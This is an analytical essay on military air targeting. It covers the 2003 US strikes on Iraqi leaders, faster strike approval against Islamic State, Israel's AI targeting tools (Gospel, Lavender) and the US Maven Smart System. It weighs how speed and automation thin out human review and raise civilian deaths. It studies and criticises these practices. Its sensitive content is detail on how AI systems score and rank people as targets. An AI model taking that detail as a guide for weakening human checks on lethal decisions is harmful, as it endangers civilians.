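Haste clearly played some part. At al-Mansur, bombs hit the house 45 minutes after word arrived that Saddam might be inside. The bomber's flight took about 12 of those minutes, which left roughly half an hour to interpret the report, prepare the attack and get a decision. Stutz (2003) wrote in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, an official article from the operations centre, that the team had to estimate the danger to civilians before any strike. But a Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the estimate for al-Mansur was inadequate because time was short, and a department source said the same of other leadership strikes.

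A better estimate might have saved some of the neighbours, but it would not have corrected the mistaken belief that Saddam was in the house. It might not have stopped the attack either. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any strike expected to kill or injure more than 30 civilians, so an accurate forecast of 18 deaths would not by itself have required his approval. In Basra, staff did produce an estimate, but it apparently allowed for heavy civilian harm because al-Majid was such a valuable target. The bomb used there was probably a 500-pound one, the smallest guided bomb available. It still destroyed the family homes on both sides, so a smaller weapon would have helped more than another hour of review.

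No amount of staff work could fix the poor location data. American intelligence tracked some leaders through their Thuraya satellite phones, but could locate the phones only to within 100 metres. The caller could be anywhere in a circle of 31,400 square metres, while the bombs used at al-Mansur typically landed within 13 metres of their aim point. It was also unclear how analysts knew who was holding the phone.

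If a strike destroyed everything within 30 metres of the centre of that circle, and the caller was equally likely to be anywhere inside it, the strike would have a 9 percent chance of killing him. Fifty such strikes should have killed four or five leaders, and the chance of killing none would have been less than 1 percent. So imprecise coordinates alone are unlikely to explain 50 failures. In many cases the leader was probably nowhere near the phone or the building, and residents interviewed after the strikes repeatedly said so. At al-Dura, the informant had reported a bunker, and the US military later acknowledged there was none.

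As with the embassy in Belgrade, more time would have helped only if it brought new evidence, such as video of who entered the house. *Off Target* mentions armed Predator drones as a better method because their operators could see the target during the attack. Bonnie Docherty, who worked on the investigation, told RFE/RL (2003) that the only way to reduce casualties from such strikes was to get better intelligence or not carry them out.

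The other air strikes of 2003 also suggest that speed was not enough to cause the harm. Human Rights Watch found no civilian deaths from the quick attacks on Iraqi forces in the field, except where aircraft used cluster bombs. Tanks outside a town are easier to identify than a man in a house, and fewer people live next to them. Attacks on fixed targets, for which staff had estimated the damage months ahead, also generally did little harm to civilians, which gives some support for slow review. The leadership strikes combined hurried review with weak evidence and crowded neighbourhoods.

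These strikes probably caused the largest share of civilian deaths in the air war, but not in the invasion as a whole. According to Human Rights Watch's *U.S.: Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003), cluster munitions killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. Ground forces fired many of those munitions, so better review of air targets would not have prevented most of the harm.

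The pace did more damage by preventing commanders from learning. Fifty strikes in about three weeks is more than two a day. A senior official at US Central Command, which ran the war, called bomb damage assessment "broken" because it could not keep up with operations. Saddam gave a television interview days after the first strike, so no analysis was needed to see that he had survived it. But investigators could learn little from the ruins at al-Mansur about who had been inside, and Vice President Dick Cheney still thought in May that the bombs there had killed Saddam. If commanders had stopped after ten failed strikes to find out what was wrong, they could have avoided the other 40.

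Baker writes that the targeting cycle was "too fast to discover it was hitting the wrong ones". This is persuasive about the series of strikes but less so about any single one. At al-Mansur, a careful officer with three more hours might still have had only the same phone signal and informant, and the meeting might have ended by then.

Leaders are the standard example of a time-sensitive target, because they move. Yet between the end of major combat and mid-November 2003, 40 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis died or were taken into custody. Troops on the ground found Saddam in December, and Slate contrasted their work with that of pilots bombing "from two miles high in the sky". Waiting therefore did less harm than the urgency of striking them suggested, although killing Saddam early might have ended the fighting sooner.

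American planners were also wrong about some targets that they had studied for years. The Air Force counted 156 time-sensitive strikes in the invasion, of which 50 were against leaders, four against terrorists and 102 against weapons of mass destruction. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons. Some of the 102 strikes may have hit real missiles or launchers. But officials at the highest levels of government had reviewed the question for months, without hurrying, and still believed that the stockpiles existed.

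### Who could approve a strike on Islamic State

Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and the United States began bombing the group in August. Iraqi soldiers, Kurdish forces and Syrian militias did most of the ground fighting, with air support from an American-led coalition.

For roughly the first year of the war against Islamic State, almost any strike that might endanger civilians needed formal approval from the four-star commander of US Central Command in Tampa, Florida. Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) reported that the Pentagon had begun to pass this authority to commanders in the region to speed up approval. i360Gov dates the change to the autumn of 2015 and adds that pilots dropped a record number of bombs that November. The coalition was also stepping up attacks on the group's oil trade,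 so delegation may not explain the whole increase.

By April 2016, commanders in the areas of heaviest fighting could approve a strike likely to kill or wound 10 civilians if they considered the target important enough. The riskiest missions still went to a higher headquarters. A limit like this sets how many civilian casualties a commander may accept. It doesn't necessarily affect how fast strikes are approved, since a general in Tampa could apply it as easily as a colonel in Iraq.

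Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's commander, issued the better-known order in late December 2016, during the battle to retake Mosul. According to Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), it allowed some coalition troops to call in air strikes "without going through a strike cell", a headquarters team that reviewed requests from the front and directed the aircraft. Arab News' *Washington changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight* quotes an American adviser named Browning, who worked with an Iraqi brigade. He said requests had previously gone "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad", but advisers at his level could now provide the support directly. A second directive followed early in 2017.

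Townsend issued his order under Barack Obama, before Donald Trump took office in January, so the Trump administration was not responsible for it. The Recorder's *US advisers now fighting alongside Iraqi* (2017) reported that by February the new administration had granted no new authorities but was giving its generals more latitude, and that hundreds of American troops were joining the Iraqi advance. Advisers close to the front could see more of the battle, which may have helped them judge targets, but they also had more occasions to request strikes.

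Commanders defended delegation by arguing that delays also get people killed. An Iraqi platoon pinned down by snipers, or in the path of a truck bomb, may need support within minutes. Colonel John Dorrian, the coalition's spokesman, said the new arrangement made support more responsive while keeping "a very high level of precision". Military Times noted that Iraqi forces had gained ground faster since the December order. They had also suffered fewer casualties in the first days of the attack on western Mosul than in the early fighting in the east.

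This argument deserves weight, because a count of civilians killed by air strikes leaves out the soldiers who died waiting for a strike and the civilians whom Islamic State killed while it held the city. But the evidence from February 2017 covered only the opening days of a battle that lasted almost five months, before Iraqi troops reached the narrow streets of the Old City. A published summary of the book *The Air War Against the Islamic State* attributes the slow pace of the war largely to a political decision to limit American casualties and avoid a large ground force. If that is right, faster approval could save individual soldiers without shortening the war by much.

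Taking care to avoid civilian harm may also conflict less with military success than the argument assumes. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites research on American special operations in which the rate of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. This is evidence against the idea that commanders must always accept civilian deaths to succeed. It does not prove that slower approval would have won battles, because better intelligence could have caused both trends.

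### Quicker approval and denser cities

Recorded civilian deaths rose sharply after the December order. Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of civilian harm, estimated that coalition strikes killed at least 1,200 civilians in 2016 and at least 3,900 in 2017. The coalition used about 31,000 bombs and missiles in 2016 and about 40,000 in 2017.

The larger number of bombs explains only a small part of the increase in deaths. The estimates imply about 40 deaths for every 1,000 bombs in 2016 and almost 100 in 2017. At the 2016 ratio, the 40,000 bombs of 2017 would have killed about 1,600 people. The ratio includes deaths that commanders accepted in advance, and Airwars also counted deaths from artillery, so it is not an error rate. But a cap on the number of strikes could not have prevented most of the increase, because each bomb had become more dangerous to civilians. Either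 the review had got worse, the coalition was bombing more crowded places, or both.

The coalition eventually acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths for the whole war, while Airwars estimated at least 8,000. *The New York Times* examined the difference after obtaining more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths, which it published in December 2021. The military's investigators blamed the mistaking of civilians for fighters in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites the newspaper's reporters visited, this mistake was a major factor in 17 percent of strikes, and those strikes accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured.

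According to Crootof, researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians. That was a different war, but 4 percent looks low by comparison. If a force seldom recognises such mistakes afterwards, no one can tell from its records whether delegation made them more common.

In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria far from any dense city, and reported killing 85 fighters. The newspaper found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering from the fighting, and that more than 120 villagers had died. The strike was one of the worst in the newspaper's investigation. It happened before Townsend's December order, so the order cannot explain it, although the 2015 delegation might have contributed.

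The move into cities probably caused more of the civilian harm in 2017 than faster approval of strikes did. Hundreds of thousands of people were still in western Mosul when the attack began in February, and Islamic State stopped many of them from leaving. The battle for Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, ran from June to October. RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (McNerney et al., 2022) gives estimates of between 744 and 1,600 civilian deaths there and reports that the battle left 60 to 80 percent of the city uninhabitable. It attributes part of the harm to decisions about how to fight the battle, including the reliance on air power and artillery with few American troops on the ground. A slower approval process would not have changed those decisions.

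It is hard to say more than "probably", because the order and the hardest urban fighting came within weeks of each other. A fair test would compare similar neighbourhoods under the old and new procedures. Eastern Mosul comes closest, since the battle there ran from October 2016 to January 2017, but only a few weeks of it fell under the new order, and the front was moving throughout. The two causes may also have reinforced each other, since a missing review matters much more when the target is a house with neighbours on every side than when it is a truck in the desert.

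On 17 March 2017, Iraqi troops in Mosul's al-Jadida district asked for help against two snipers on a roof, and an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb. The house collapsed and more than 100 civilians died, making it the deadliest known coalition strike in the city. American investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed inside, which some residents disputed. The investigators also concluded that neither the Iraqis nor the coalition knew families were sheltering there. A second team reviewing the same video might not have known either, but it could have asked whether killing two snipers was worth destroying a house in a district where thousands of people were trapped.

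## Israel's target bank, from shortage in 2006 to mass production in Gaza

Israel's air force used up its prepared targets in Lebanon in 2006, and intelligence officers say it did so again in Gaza in 2014 and 2021. The military treated this as a failure of intelligence work and spent years correcting it, first with more staff and then with software. Its record is useful because the same military fought wars before and after the change. But much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers, and the military disputes their most serious claims.

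### A bank that lasted a week

On 12 July 2006, Hezbollah, an Iran-backed armed movement in Lebanon, killed three Israeli soldiers near the border and captured two. Israeli aircraft took off within 90 minutes for a raid planned in advance. *The use of the air arm during Operation Change of Direction* (De Koster, 2009) lists about 17 command posts, bases and bridges among the first targets, and finds that Israel's leaders had no detailed plan for the war they were starting.

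The air force began the 2006 war with only dozens of vetted targets and ran out within the first week, according to a *Financial Times* article carried by the Irish Times. Egozi, an aviation journalist in Tel Aviv, also described crews working from a pre-set "bank". In *Learning from Lebanon*, Lambeth (2012) blames poor intelligence for the air force's failure to find the targets it most wanted, Hezbollah's leaders and its short-range Katyusha rockets. Fighters hid the rockets in storerooms and ordinary buildings. The air force's commander had warned a month before the war that his crews would destroy at most 3 percent of the Katyushas. On 26 July the military's deputy chief, Major General Moshe Kaplinsky, told his superior, "We can't go on like this", and asked for a ground offensive.

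Yet the air force went on to strike about 7,000 targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Israel’s 2006 War With Hezbollah* (2011). Published counts differ in the period they cover and in what they include.

| Where the count appears | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Irish Times | Before the war | Dozens | Vetted targets in the bank |
| Lambeth | First seven days | About 650 | Targets that aircraft engaged |
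| de Koster, from the Israeli military | 12 to 22 July | 2,000 | Targets attacked |
| de Koster, from the air force | 12 July to 6 August | More than 4,600 | Targets attacked |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | Whole war | About 7,000 | Approved targets struck |

These figures are inconsistent. The air force would have had to strike almost 340 targets a day to get from 650 on 18 July to 2,000 on 22 July, but de Koster's log lists only 52 for 18 July and 124 for 21 July. The military's running total may include artillery fire or count several points at one site. Even so, aircraft clearly attacked far more targets after the bank ran out than the bank had ever held. If the last two totals are comparable, the pace also rose, averaging about 180 targets a day up to 6 August and about 300 a day afterwards.

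The log also shows that on 18 July the military dropped leaflets in southern Lebanon warning that it would regard any lorry as suspect. By late July crews were bombing places from which Hezbollah had fired or might fire rockets, and the roads leading there. On 9 August de Koster noted that target descriptions were becoming vague, and the next day's list included three petrol stations. At Qana on 30 July, the air force misidentified a target, destroyed an apartment building and killed a large number of civilians. It then suspended its attacks in southern Lebanon for 48 hours to investigate, which American commanders had not done during their failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003.

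So the shortage probably widened the bombing, but it doesn't explain all of the strikes. Israel bombed bridges on the first day and Beirut's airport on the second, while it still had prepared targets. It began bombing Hezbollah's headquarters district in Beirut after rockets reached the suburbs of Haifa, and Lambeth attributes much of the damage to civilian life to the Israeli government's choices. The shortage also didn't shorten the war, which continued for about four weeks after the target bank ran out, grew into a ground offensive in its last days and ended with a UN-brokered ceasefire.

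### A staff of hundreds

The air force also ran short of targets in Gaza, the Palestinian territory that Hamas has ruled since 2007. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Those who had served in earlier wars in Gaza said that no targets of military value remained after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. But the 2014 war lasted 51 days, and in its last four days aircraft destroyed four multi-storey buildings to press Hamas into a ceasefire.

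In 2019 the military created a directorate to build up the target bank before wars began. It employed hundreds of people and used AI to sort data from existing sensors and sources. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, explained the reasoning. He wrote that people were a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and that a "target machine" could remove it.

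Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff who oversaw the change, described its effect in a 2023 interview, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, the directorate produced 100 new ones a day, and the military attacked half of them, according to Kochavi.

Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase, but Kochavi was comparing ordinary years with days of intense fighting, when far more information comes in. At a conference reported by JNS, he said the directorate found as many targets in a month or two as the military had previously found in a year, which is a six- to twelvefold increase.

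More staff can explain only a small part of the wartime rate of 100 targets a day. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who worked on targeting for the Israeli government, estimated in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. At that pace, 300 officers would produce 2.5 to 5 a day. Software, better wartime intelligence and lighter checking must account for the rest, in unknown shares. One member of the directorate told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target" and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. NATO's demand for 2,000 targets in Kosovo created much the same incentive.

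The magazine also collected figures for each war in Gaza, from which the daily rates follow.

| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The directorate was already operating in 2021, yet aircraft struck fewer targets a day than in 2008 or 2012, so a larger supply of targets did not automatically lead to more strikes. The daily rate tripled only in 2023, after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October and the government ordered a different kind of war.

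It is also odd that the officers remember running out of targets in 2021, while Kochavi says half of the new ones were not attacked. Both could be right if many of the new targets had little military value, or if striking them would have killed more civilians than the rules then allowed.

### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how people move. The system reportedly gives a location and an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. An analyst then confirms the target, and a commander approves or rejects it.

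According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli air force's targets in Gaza fall into four groups: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, which officers said the army bombs mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The file on such a building usually contains some link to an armed group, such as an office on one floor.

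It is unclear how much of this work the software does by itself. In the RUSI commentary, Noah Sylvia thinks it more likely that the software finds patterns and people create the targets. Sylvia also reports that the military aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and the analyst's. But if the analyst starts from the system's recommendation, a match is no more an independent check than the later reviews were before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

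Staff also use software after targets have been produced. Fire Factory helps them plan air strikes quickly, and Sylvia (2025) dates its first combat use to 2021.

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the military developed it in 2020. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's score. The scores also fed into the Gospel.

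Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred the probable method from a lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200. Programmers give the system data on a set of people the military already believes to be militants and a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. The system identifies what the first group has in common and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble it. Because it has no group of confirmed civilians to learn from, it is likely to confuse militants with people whose data looks similar, such as police officers or relatives who often talk to a militant by phone.

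Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", follows mobile phones and alerts an officer when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool and warned that people in a war zone may suddenly change phones or numbers.

### Twenty seconds a name

The most detailed testimony appeared in April 2024 in a second +972 investigation, archived as AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). It quotes six intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's results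 without examining the evidence behind them.

The officers said the remaining identity check for junior suspects took about 20 seconds. They listened to check whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This could catch a wife using her husband's phone, but not a son or brother.

If 10 percent of the 37,000 marks were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. That is less than half the time Mimran's 20 officers spent on each target, which was between 480 and 960 hours if they worked eight-hour days. Their time, however, included finding the target as well as checking it.

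The figure of 3,700 people wrongly marked is rough, because a sample of 300 with 10 percent errors would be consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. An error rate of 10 percent would also leave 33,300 correct marks, more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel estimated Hamas had in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, or the error rate could have been higher. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so the figure is not a count of wrongful deaths.

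The error rate also depended on where officers set the threshold. A senior officer called B. said that superiors kept shouting for more targets, and that "in a day without targets" the team attacked people with lower scores. The system then also flagged police officers and civil defence workers. As in Korea in November 1950, people responded to a shortage of targets by loosening the definition of one, but in Israel an officer could do this by changing one number. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

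None of the officers gave an error rate for the old manual process, so we can't tell whether 10 percent was worse. B. defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious objection to the idea that human review protects people, because a grieving or angry analyst with two days to study a target may use that time to find reasons to attack it. But using the system could not ensure restraint either, since commanders chose the threshold and decided what to do with the scores.

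### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the *Guardian*. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. In a longer paper published that June, the IDF (2024) described Lavender and the Gospel as aids to analysts and disputed reports that they select targets autonomously.

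The military's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which the speaker described using machine learning to find "new terrorists", ranking the results and choosing a threshold. The claim about human review is harder to test because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, since an analyst who listens to a voice for 20 seconds has in some sense examined the target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

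The six officers are a small and perhaps disaffected group, and the dates they gave fit together poorly. One said that mass attacks on junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came after about two weeks, so the period of unchecked use may have been short. After the earlier investigation, the reporter, Yuval Abraham, had told Democracy Now! (2023) that his knowledge was partial and that military censors had to vet everything he published. The censors may have kept him from publishing some of what he learned, but their vetting does not confirm what he did publish.

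### How many civilians a strike could kill

The army changed its rules while it expanded its use of software. In earlier wars, the officers said, it bombed only senior commanders in their homes and permitted no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target. It allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. An American general who helped run the war against Islamic State recalled that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

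The number of civilian deaths permitted per strike can matter far more than the error rate. Suppose an air force strikes 100 people it has identified as junior militants, is wrong about 10 of them, and may kill up to 15 civilians each time. The rules then allow up to 1,500 civilian deaths, not counting the targets. Perfect identification would save the 10 people wrongly targeted and prevent at most 150 of those deaths. Lowering the limit from 15 to 5 would prevent up to 1,000. The actual numbers would be lower, because many strikes would kill fewer civilians than the limit.

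B. said the limit fell from 15 to 5 after the first week, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The limit later rose again. The same teams had the same kind of software throughout, so the rule alone was enough to hold back some strikes.

A limit of this kind works only if staff know who is in the building. The military relied partly on mobile phone signals to estimate where people were, at a time when Gaza had little electricity to charge phones. Human Rights Watch found that population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza, in data the military had apparently published by mistake, matched a ten-year-old census. An estimate based on such data could undercount the people in a crowded house and put it under the limit.

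The timing also suggests that the rules mattered. In the first five days the military struck 2,687 targets, or 537 a day, a faster pace than the average for the first five weeks. It classed 1,329 of them as power targets, compared with nine in the whole 2021 war, though the two figures may not use quite the same definition. Officers did not yet have permission to adopt Lavender's list wholesale, although they already had the Gospel and a large target bank.

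The number of families that lost ten or more members gives a rough estimate of how much the larger number of targets contributed to the deaths. In the 2014 war, 20 families in Gaza had losses this large. By 11 November 2023, United Nations data showed at least 312. If strikes had been as deadly to families as in 2014, 15,000 targets would have led to about 50 to 60 such families. Most of the increase therefore came from greater harm per target rather than from the number of targets. This is consistent with the decision to bomb more homes and to stop requiring warnings before many attacks. But ground fighting and artillery also contributed to the deaths, and the comparison leaves out families that lost fewer than ten members.

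Software still made some of the new policy practical. According to the officers, the army first decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing and only then found that it had to automate, because its analysts had never tracked junior members. At 480 hours a target, a thousand officers working 12 hours a day would have needed four years to process 37,000 people. While the rules allowed attacks on homes only when the target was a senior commander, the labour needed for each target was a redundant limit. Once the rules changed, it would have become the main limit if the army had kept the old procedure. This is the best evidence so far of a hidden safeguard, though the army might have dropped the procedure even without software, as MacArthur did in Korea.

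The supply of bombs was the next bottleneck, and at first it made the harm worse. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants to save guided ones, which meant destroying the whole house. The military says that the clear majority of its munitions were guided. One of the three officers said that commanders later stopped attacking junior militants, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. Other officers attributed the change to American pressure and to most homes already being damaged or empty.

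The military argues that its tools reduced civilian harm. It told the *Washington Post*, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that compiling information more effectively makes targeting more accurate. That is plausible for any one target if analysts spend the time they save checking it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which Sylvia wrote about nine months into the war, concluded that the evidence pointed more to speed than to accuracy.

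### From Lebanon to Iran

By September 2024 Israel had thousands of vetted targets in Lebanon instead of dozens. In one day its aircraft hit 1,600 of them, eight times the daily average of 2006, and Lebanon had its deadliest day in decades. Kochavi had called the approach a "victory doctrine". According to The Irish Times, it aims to destroy an enemy's forces quickly, before foreign outrage over civilian deaths makes Israel stop. If the doctrine works, a large target bank should shorten a war, but it had not done so in Gaza, where the fighting had lasted almost a year and Hamas still refused to surrender.

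Israel next expanded its target bank for Iran. The two countries fought for 12 days in June 2025. In March 2026, with the United States now also attacking Iran, a military source said in Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* that the number of targets had grown by "hundreds of percent" in less than a year, meaning it had at least tripled. Some of the growth came from tracking headquarters, missiles and senior officials that Iran had moved. But the list also had new categories, such as government and internal security sites that had not interested the planners in 2025.

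These additions could prolong a campaign, because a list of missile factories is finite, while an effort to stop a government from functioning can continue as long as officials find somewhere else to meet. The source said that Israel had bombed the place where Iranian officials were due to vote on a new supreme leader. Aircraft watching Tehran also supplied new targets during the war, and the air force had already struck dozens that were not in the bank when the war began. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, a commander of one of the military's data units said that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now used the same system and data. This should reduce mistakes caused by outdated copies.

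There is more direct evidence that the bank made the war easier to start. Before the attack, Israel's head of military intelligence went to the United States and showed American agencies what the source called an "unprecedented scope of targets". The source said this gave the agencies confidence that Israel could carry out the campaign, and Ynetnews reported that it helped convince the United States to join. But the source had an interest in crediting military intelligence, and the United States had its own reasons to join. Israel also went to war in 2006 within hours of an ambush, although it had only dozens of prepared targets, so a small bank does not stop a government that feels it must respond at once. A large bank probably matters more when leaders have months to decide and an ally to persuade.

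## The Maven system: doing the work of 2,000 people with 20

The United States was removing the same bottleneck with its own software. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google supplied early algorithms but left after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir took its place and built the Maven Smart System, which American headquarters now use to find, choose and assign targets, including in the 2026 war against Iran.

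### From a drone camera to a strike order

Before Maven, people built the case for a target by hand, copying information between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project in its first years, estimated that staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the data on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, including drones, satellites and radar.

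Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label. According to *Artificial Bureaucracy*, three clicks then turn the detection into a formal entry in a queue. The queue looks like a project manager's board, with a column for each stage, and targets move across it from left to right. Officers use it to approve, reject and prioritize targets, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*.

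The software also ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike each target, by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one. Depending on who is using the system, the target then goes to a more senior officer for approval or straight to the unit that will strike it. Staff can watch the attack on the same screen and store the damage assessment there.

People still make the formal decisions to accept the label, choose the target and weapon, and approve the strike. But they no longer have to track down most of the information, move it between systems or list the possible weapons. If Baker is right about friction, some of those chores gave people a chance to notice mistakes. For example, a clerk copying coordinates from one system to another may notice that the data in the two systems don't match.

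Palantir added large language models to Maven in late 2024. Officers can use them to ask questions about the data in ordinary English, summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Baker thinks the language models matter little, because they neither detect targets nor match them with weapons. But CSIS cites an official who told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them.

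Both accounts could be right. Once computer vision had sped up the search for targets, reading reports may have become the slowest stage, and a language model can speed that up without examining any images. An error in the model's summary of a report would then matter, even though the model had no part in detecting the target.

Maven's detection was unreliable in the most recent published tests. Tech Brew reports that in 2024 it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, puts Maven's accuracy at 30 percent for tanks in snow. The models have probably improved since then, and people can't examine most of the images anyway. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a single day.

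Analysts can't always rely on a confidence score to know which labels to doubt. A different Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 percent, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

### Where the 2,000 people went

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source of the best-known claim about Maven. It reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using the system, matched the performance of the 2003 team for time-critical targets in Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the corps developed the system.

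The figure of 2,000 is close to the whole staff of the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, many of whom planned missions, allotted tankers and escorts or assessed damage rather than choosing targets. The corps was mainly practising with artillery and missiles, which need no tankers or escorts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call planning air missions "significantly more complex" than the Army's targeting cycle.

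The figure of 20 also leaves out the contractors who helped the corps. At least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped build the software, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers. The other 1,980 people therefore fall into at least three groups: those whose jobs the exercise did not require, those whose work moved to contractors, and those whom software replaced. The comparison counts all three as labour saved, so a hundredfold saving is almost certainly too high.

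The main safety question is whether the missing staff included people who would have objected to a bad target. The British officers who slowed some shifts in 2003 worked in that operations centre. Baker writes that disagreements about targeting stopped once Scarlet Dragon removed the staff. This is plausible, but a smaller staff can still disagree, and nobody has published a count of objections before and after.

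The exercises were a poor test of whether staff would stop a bad strike. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open on an Army base, and a Marine missile unit hit it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that passing the target to the Marines took 743 minutes, and that later teams did it in under a minute. The tank had no civilians nearby and could not have been a school mistaken for a military target. Everyone also knew there was a target to find. An exercise like this can measure speed, but it can measure caution only if the organisers plant false targets and count how many the staff reject.

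The 2003 benchmark is also a measure of speed. Probasco says that team is widely considered the most efficient in American military history, yet all 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders missed the person they were meant to kill. A small team could work as fast and still make the same mistakes.

Maven's early use in real wars was slower than the exercises suggest. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps passed possible targets, which it called "points of interest", to the Ukrainians, who decided what to hit. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, puts the number at 70 on some days, with a record of 267. Airwars reports that in February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that Maven had helped to identify. Other limits, such as the supply of weapons or the government's aims, probably held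 down the number of strikes in both cases.

### Seventy-two seconds a decision

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. Baker calculates that this allows 3.6 seconds per decision. If 20 people work in parallel, each has 72 seconds per decision.

A single commander who had to approve every target would have 3.6 seconds for each. If all 20 people divided the targets among themselves, each deciding alone and doing nothing else for the hour, they would have 72 seconds per target. If every target instead needed review by an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, each review would average 24 seconds.

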